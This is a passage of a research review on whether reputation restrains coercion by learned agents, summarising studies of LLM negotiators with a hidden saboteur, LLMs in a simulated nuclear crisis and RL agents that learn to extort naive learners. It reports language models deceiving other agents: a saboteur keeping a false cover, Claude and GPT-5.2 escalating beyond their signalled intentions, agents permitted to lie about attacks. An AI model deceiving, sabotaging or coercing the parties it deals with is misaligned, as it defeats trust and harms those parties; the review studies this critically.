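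Partner choice makes extortion even harder. An agent that can leave for a reliable cooperator expects 2 points per round instead of 0.8, so the extortioner can keep only partners that have no better alternative or don't recognise the extortion.

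## Do reputations restrain learned agents in bargaining and conflict?

Bargaining theory predicts that a visible record can either help or restrain a coercer, depending on whether the target is better off giving in. Few experiments have tested this with agents that learned their behaviour. The closest ones placed language models in a nuclear crisis, a war over shared resources and a negotiation with a hidden saboteur. In all three, agents could earn a good or bad reputation but could not switch partners.

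### A saboteur among five negotiators

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces TASMAN, a series of negotiations in which one of five parties secretly wants the talks to fail. In each game, a company seeks approval for a project, such as a network of small freight depots, from a city transport department, an aviation safety board, a couriers' guild and a privacy group. A deal settles five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately scores every deal out of 100 and has a minimum score below which it does better without one.

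The five parties take turns proposing a package, and the others vote on it. A package passes if at least four parties accept it, counting the proposer, and the talks fail if none has passed after 15 rounds. The same parties play 20 games in a row.

The saboteur posed as the aviation safety board. Its instructions set its minimum above 100, so no deal could satisfy it, and required it to keep its public explanations consistent with that role. Every game contained at least seven packages that all four honest parties should have accepted, and those four could pass one without the saboteur's vote.

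Agents did not remember earlier games. They carried over only a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties, starting at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating it after each game:

- With the *beta method*, the model counted helpful and obstructive acts in the transcript, such as keeping a commitment or raising a new objection once others had met the old one. A program then applied a version of the beta formula.
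- With the *rubric*, the model rated each party on five fixed measures and chose how to weight them. One measure was how often the party helped to reject a deal that needed just one more vote.
- With *free judgement*, the model chose its own criteria.

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning. The other models tested either agreed in nearly every game without trust scores or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

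By the fifth game, the honest agents usually identified the saboteur, giving it their lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments in the main setting, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Free judgement worked best for Gemini and worst for Grok, while the reverse was true of the rubric. The beta method was the most consistent. It left the saboteur's score close to 0.5, and the saboteur stood out mainly because the honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80.

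This saboteur obstructed from the first game, which made it easier to find than one that built trust first. In this version of the beta formula, old evidence loses a tenth of its weight after each game, and a new game adds at most one unit. A party's score therefore levels off at 11/12 (about 0.92) after a long run of good reports. If every later report were bad, the score would fall to 0.83 after one game and would still be above 0.5 after six.

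### Why knowing the saboteur was not enough

Some agents received only their trust scores, while others also received advice on how to use them. The advice was that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get, and that they shouldn't make concessions to a party whose vote they would never win.

The table shows how many games ended in a deal. When agents formed scores themselves, they always used free judgement. In the main setting, two of the four honest parties had instructions to bargain hard, and in the other setting one did.

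| | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Scores, no advice | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Scores and advice | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Advice, every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Advice, random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

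The largest gain was 23 percentage points, for Grok with one hard bargainer. Without advice, trust scores never raised agreement by a statistically significant amount, whichever method produced them. Sarker and colleagues conclude that trust helps only when agents receive explicit guidance.

That describes Grok better than Gemini. With one hard bargainer, Gemini's agreement rate rose by 12 points with scores alone and by 16 with both scores and advice, so adding the advice made a difference of only 4 points. The 12-point rise was not significant, however. With two hard bargainers, Gemini's agreement rate did not rise in either condition.

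The last two rows of the table separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the information in the scores. Advice with random scores raised Grok's rate from 45.5 to 55.5 per cent, although this increase could be due to chance. Real scores raised it by a further 13 points. On these figures, a little over half of the 23-point gain came from the scores' information about whom to trust.

Sarker and colleagues also gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement was 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than among the unadvised agents, depending on the method. The unadvised agents therefore already had the information they needed but failed to use it.

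The voting rule explains much of this failure. A deal can pass with one rejection but not two, and the saboteur can always cast the first, so every honest party effectively has a veto. In about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting, and up to 48 per cent of Grok's, a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected a package that all the honest parties could have accepted. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but its private reasoning showed in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that it understood its own vote to be decisive.

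### Did the saboteur change course?

The experiment doesn't show that reputation restrained the agent. The agent's instructions warned that a constant blocker loses influence and suggested voting with the majority when its own vote made no difference. Concern for its reputation could therefore have made it hide its blocking better, but it had no reason to want a deal. It also never saw the scores that others gave it. Sarker and colleagues kept its instructions the same throughout and don't report whether its votes changed from game to game.

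Reputation instead helped the honest parties work around the saboteur. Without trust scores, at most 13 per cent of the proposals classified were designed to pass without a distrusted party's vote. With scores and advice, the share was 41 to 52 per cent. This is a limited form of partner choice, because the honest parties could leave the saboteur out of a deal but not out of the negotiation.

Some agents counted the saboteur's stubbornness in its favour. When Grok used free judgement with advice, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the other two honest parties. Hard bargainers often described its steady rejection as predictable and reliable, while the others called it inflexible. Each organisation always had the same role, so the difference may also reflect which organisation an agent represented.

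The opposite mistake also occurred when Gemini used the rubric. Most of its votes on proposals from distrusted parties concerned honest hard bargainers, and only 27 to 30 per cent concerned the saboteur. A score that doesn't distinguish hard bargainers from parties that want no deal can lead agents to punish the wrong party.

A self-interested bargainer whose goal was a larger share, rather than no deal, would be a better test of restraint because it could gain by moderating its demands once others began to avoid it.

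### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied agents that could make threats and had to decide whether to carry them out. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played two-player games in which each player led a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

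In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, declared an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the declared intention, which Payne calls a signal. The 30 options ranged from surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and each could later see a record of what the other had declared and done. Older events faded from this record, but large betrayals stayed.

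Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signalled 72 to 75 per cent of the time overall, and Gemini did so 50 per cent of the time. How often Claude did so depended heavily on how far it escalated.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

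Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and using it once the crisis turned nuclear. That would resemble reputation milking in a market.

The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it appears to sort the turns by Claude's actions. If an agent chose its signals and actions independently, with no plan to deceive, its most aggressive actions would still nearly always exceed their signals, and its mildest actions almost never would. A better test would sort the turns by signal, or check whether honest turns came first and led the opponent to lower its guard. Accidents in the simulation also pushed some nuclear-level actions further up the scale, but they affected at most 15 per cent of such actions, so they can't explain most of the gap.

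It is also unclear whether a false signal could have misled an opponent about the current move. Payne describes the signals in one place as communication within a turn, but elsewhere says that neither side saw the other's current signal before choosing an action. If the second description is right, an opponent learned of a signal only together with the action, so a false signal couldn't disguise the current move, though it could affect the opponent's expectations for later turns.

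GPT-5.2's opponents mostly believed that it would do what it said, but in games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Other models escalated against it safely, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against them. With a known deadline, it won six of eight games. In one of these, after 18 turns that Payne describes as restrained, it ordered a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced as a reason to expect a conventional attack.

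The deadline pattern fits the theory of milking, but Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned its surprise or changed its behaviour when defeat was close.

### Why credibility did not produce restraint

A credible threat should deter an opponent that does better by yielding, but in Payne's simulation, yielding was usually a losing move. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. An agent that expected its opponent to use tactical nuclear weapons therefore had a reason to escalate at least as far. Fighting weakened both sides' forces, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war at the same time.

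This helps to explain why threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and signals as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight concession options. The few successful cases of deterrence involved agents that had carried out earlier threats.

Payne describes a "credibility trap", in which two opponents that believe each other escalate faster. His main example is Claude's game against itself, in which both sides had high credibility, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Mutual belief can speed up a conflict if each side believes the other will attack and expects to lose ground by waiting.

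The other two games between identical models don't support a general rule. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility, but they played for all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Each model played itself only once, and Claude and GPT-5.2 did so in different scenarios, so credibility may not have caused the difference in speed. What an agent is known for may matter more than how firmly others believe it, since Claude was credible as an aggressor and GPT-5.2 as a cautious opponent.

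Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The prompts also invited aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable and ambitious and the other as anxious not to look weak, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The models may have been imitating how such leaders behave in Cold War writing. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles, so the roles can't explain everything. This is a fair argument about differences between models, but it doesn't show how any of them would act in a real dispute or in a simulation that rewarded compromise.

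### Announcing an attack and carrying it out

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* tested a public record of honesty more directly, using a sustainability game. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents, each linked to about five neighbours, played for up to 40 turns. They owned polluting industry, green industry and military forces. An agent with more forces than a neighbour could attack that neighbour and seize some of its industry. Polluting industry, and any forces not offset by green industry, used up a shared biosphere. Everyone lost if the biosphere ran out. The prompt falsely told agents that they could restore it.

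In most of the main runs, agents could announce whom they would attack next turn. In half of those runs, they also saw a summary of how often each neighbour's announcements had matched its actions.

This record of truthfulness barely changed the number of attacks. There were about 345 attacks per run with or without it when the prompt permitted lying, and between 312 and 321 when the prompt didn't mention lying. But the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13 per cent to zero. The average biosphere left at the end rose from 46 to 61 per cent of the original stock when the prompt permitted lying, and from 40 to 54 per cent when it didn't mention lying.

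The paper's summary of its findings attributes slower depletion, but not greater honesty, to the truthfulness record. The drop in lying that the summary highlights came from telling agents how much of the biosphere was left.

Such a record might not reduce attacks, because an agent that announces an attack and then carries it out has a perfect record. Neighbours can use the record to predict the agent's behaviour, but it does not count the attack against the agent. As the previous section explained, a coercer may even benefit from being known to keep its word. To discourage attacks, the record would have to show whom an agent had attacked, and other agents would have to treat aggressors worse.

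The healthier biosphere isn't evidence of peace either, because fighting can slow its depletion. Surplus forces consume the biosphere, and a successful attack destroys equal amounts of the attacker's and the target's forces. When agents could make announcements, the biosphere ran out in 7 per cent of runs, down from 40 per cent, but attacks rose from 303 to 334 per run and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent.

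### Extorting an agent that is still learning

The language models in these experiments had fixed parameters, but a reinforcement learner's parameters change as it plays, which gives its opponent another way to exploit it. The extortion strategies in the previous section did this, but people had designed them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can learn by themselves to influence an opponent's learning.

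A *naive* learner treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. It plays a batch of games, adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward, and then plays the next batch. A *learning-aware* agent observes a history spanning many of these batches and is trained to maximise its total reward over all of them. It can therefore learn that a move which lowers its reward now will change how the other player behaves later.

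Each move has only a tiny effect on the naive learner. If the learner adjusts after a batch of 100 games, a move in one game accounts for roughly a hundredth of the adjustment. But the adjustment applies to all 100 games in the next batch, so the move's total effect is about as large as fully changing one later game. The training method of Meulemans and colleagues adds up these small effects across the batch. According to them, an earlier method lost much of this signal because it gave too much weight to the current game.

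In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, but cooperation could emerge when learning-aware agents played each other. This fits the payoffs, since two extortioners that hold out against each other both get nothing, which gives each a reason to look for a better strategy. Meulemans and colleagues also note that, in earlier work, adding a learning-aware agent to a group of naive ones often improved everyone's results by steering the group away from constant defection.

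The agents respond to their own history with the other player, and no third party hears about the extortion, so none of this requires a reputation in the usual sense. Later opponents could learn of the extortion from a public record, but a naive learner would benefit only if it could act on that information, for instance by refusing to play. If it had to keep playing and only adjusted to whatever earned more, it would probably make the same concessions.

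### Fair splits without a reputation

Learners can also reach a fair outcome without any public record. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal. In a single round, a responder that cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer almost nothing. Zheng, Ou and colleagues review work showing that Q-learners can nevertheless arrive at fair splits.

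A rough calculation shows how this could happen between two players that meet repeatedly. Suppose the proposer offers 2 points out of 10, and that one rejection would raise all its later offers to 5. The responder gives up 2 points now and gains 3 in each later round. If another round follows with probability w, rejecting pays when

3w/(1 − w) > 2, or w > 0.4.

The proposer learns that offering 2 earns it nothing, while offering 5 earns it 5. The players reach fair splits without scores, labels or gossip. If a designer had given them a reputation system, observers could easily have credited the system with those splits.

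An experiment therefore needs a baseline in which agents play the same game without useful information about each other. The random scores in TASMAN provide one, and agents that received them still reached a deal in 33.5 to 55.5 per cent of their games. Only improvement beyond that rate is evidence that trust scores helped.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to combine threats, public records and partner choice among learned agents. The agents in *CoopEval* saw each other's records, but they played social dilemmas without explicit threats and could not choose their partners. RepuNet's agents could cut links, but they could not threaten each other either. Payne's agents could threaten, but each had only one possible opponent.

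A suitable experiment could use the threat from the previous section, in which one agent can destroy 8 points of another's property and demands 3 points not to. It would vary whether later targets see what the threatener did before, and whether a target can leave. It would also have to vary whether leaving protects the target from the threat. Bargaining theory suggests the following results.

| | Record hidden | Record visible |
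|---|---|---|
| Target can't leave | Few targets believe the threat | More targets pay |
| Target can leave and escape the threat | Targets leave after the first demand | Targets avoid the threatener from the start |
| Target can leave but not escape the threat | Few targets believe the threat | More targets pay |

These predictions assume that agents understand their incentives, and the experiments above give reasons to doubt that current agents would behave as predicted. TASMAN's agents often failed to act on accurate scores, and Payne's models rarely backed down, even from opponents they believed. The experiment should therefore include a version with random records, and it should let each agent see its own record so it can try to protect it.

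Experiments should also vary what the record shows. A record of only whether an agent kept its word would give an extortioner that carries out its threats the same good score as an honest trader. A second record could list every threat an agent had made, whether or not it carried them out. If threats became less common only with the second record, that would suggest agents were avoiding coercion itself rather than broken promises.

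The agents should have to discover coercion themselves, because an experiment that instructs them to make threats can't test whether reputation would have stopped them from starting. The experiment would need to record demands and payments as well as attacks, because the number of carried-out threats falls to zero both when nobody makes threats and when every target pays.
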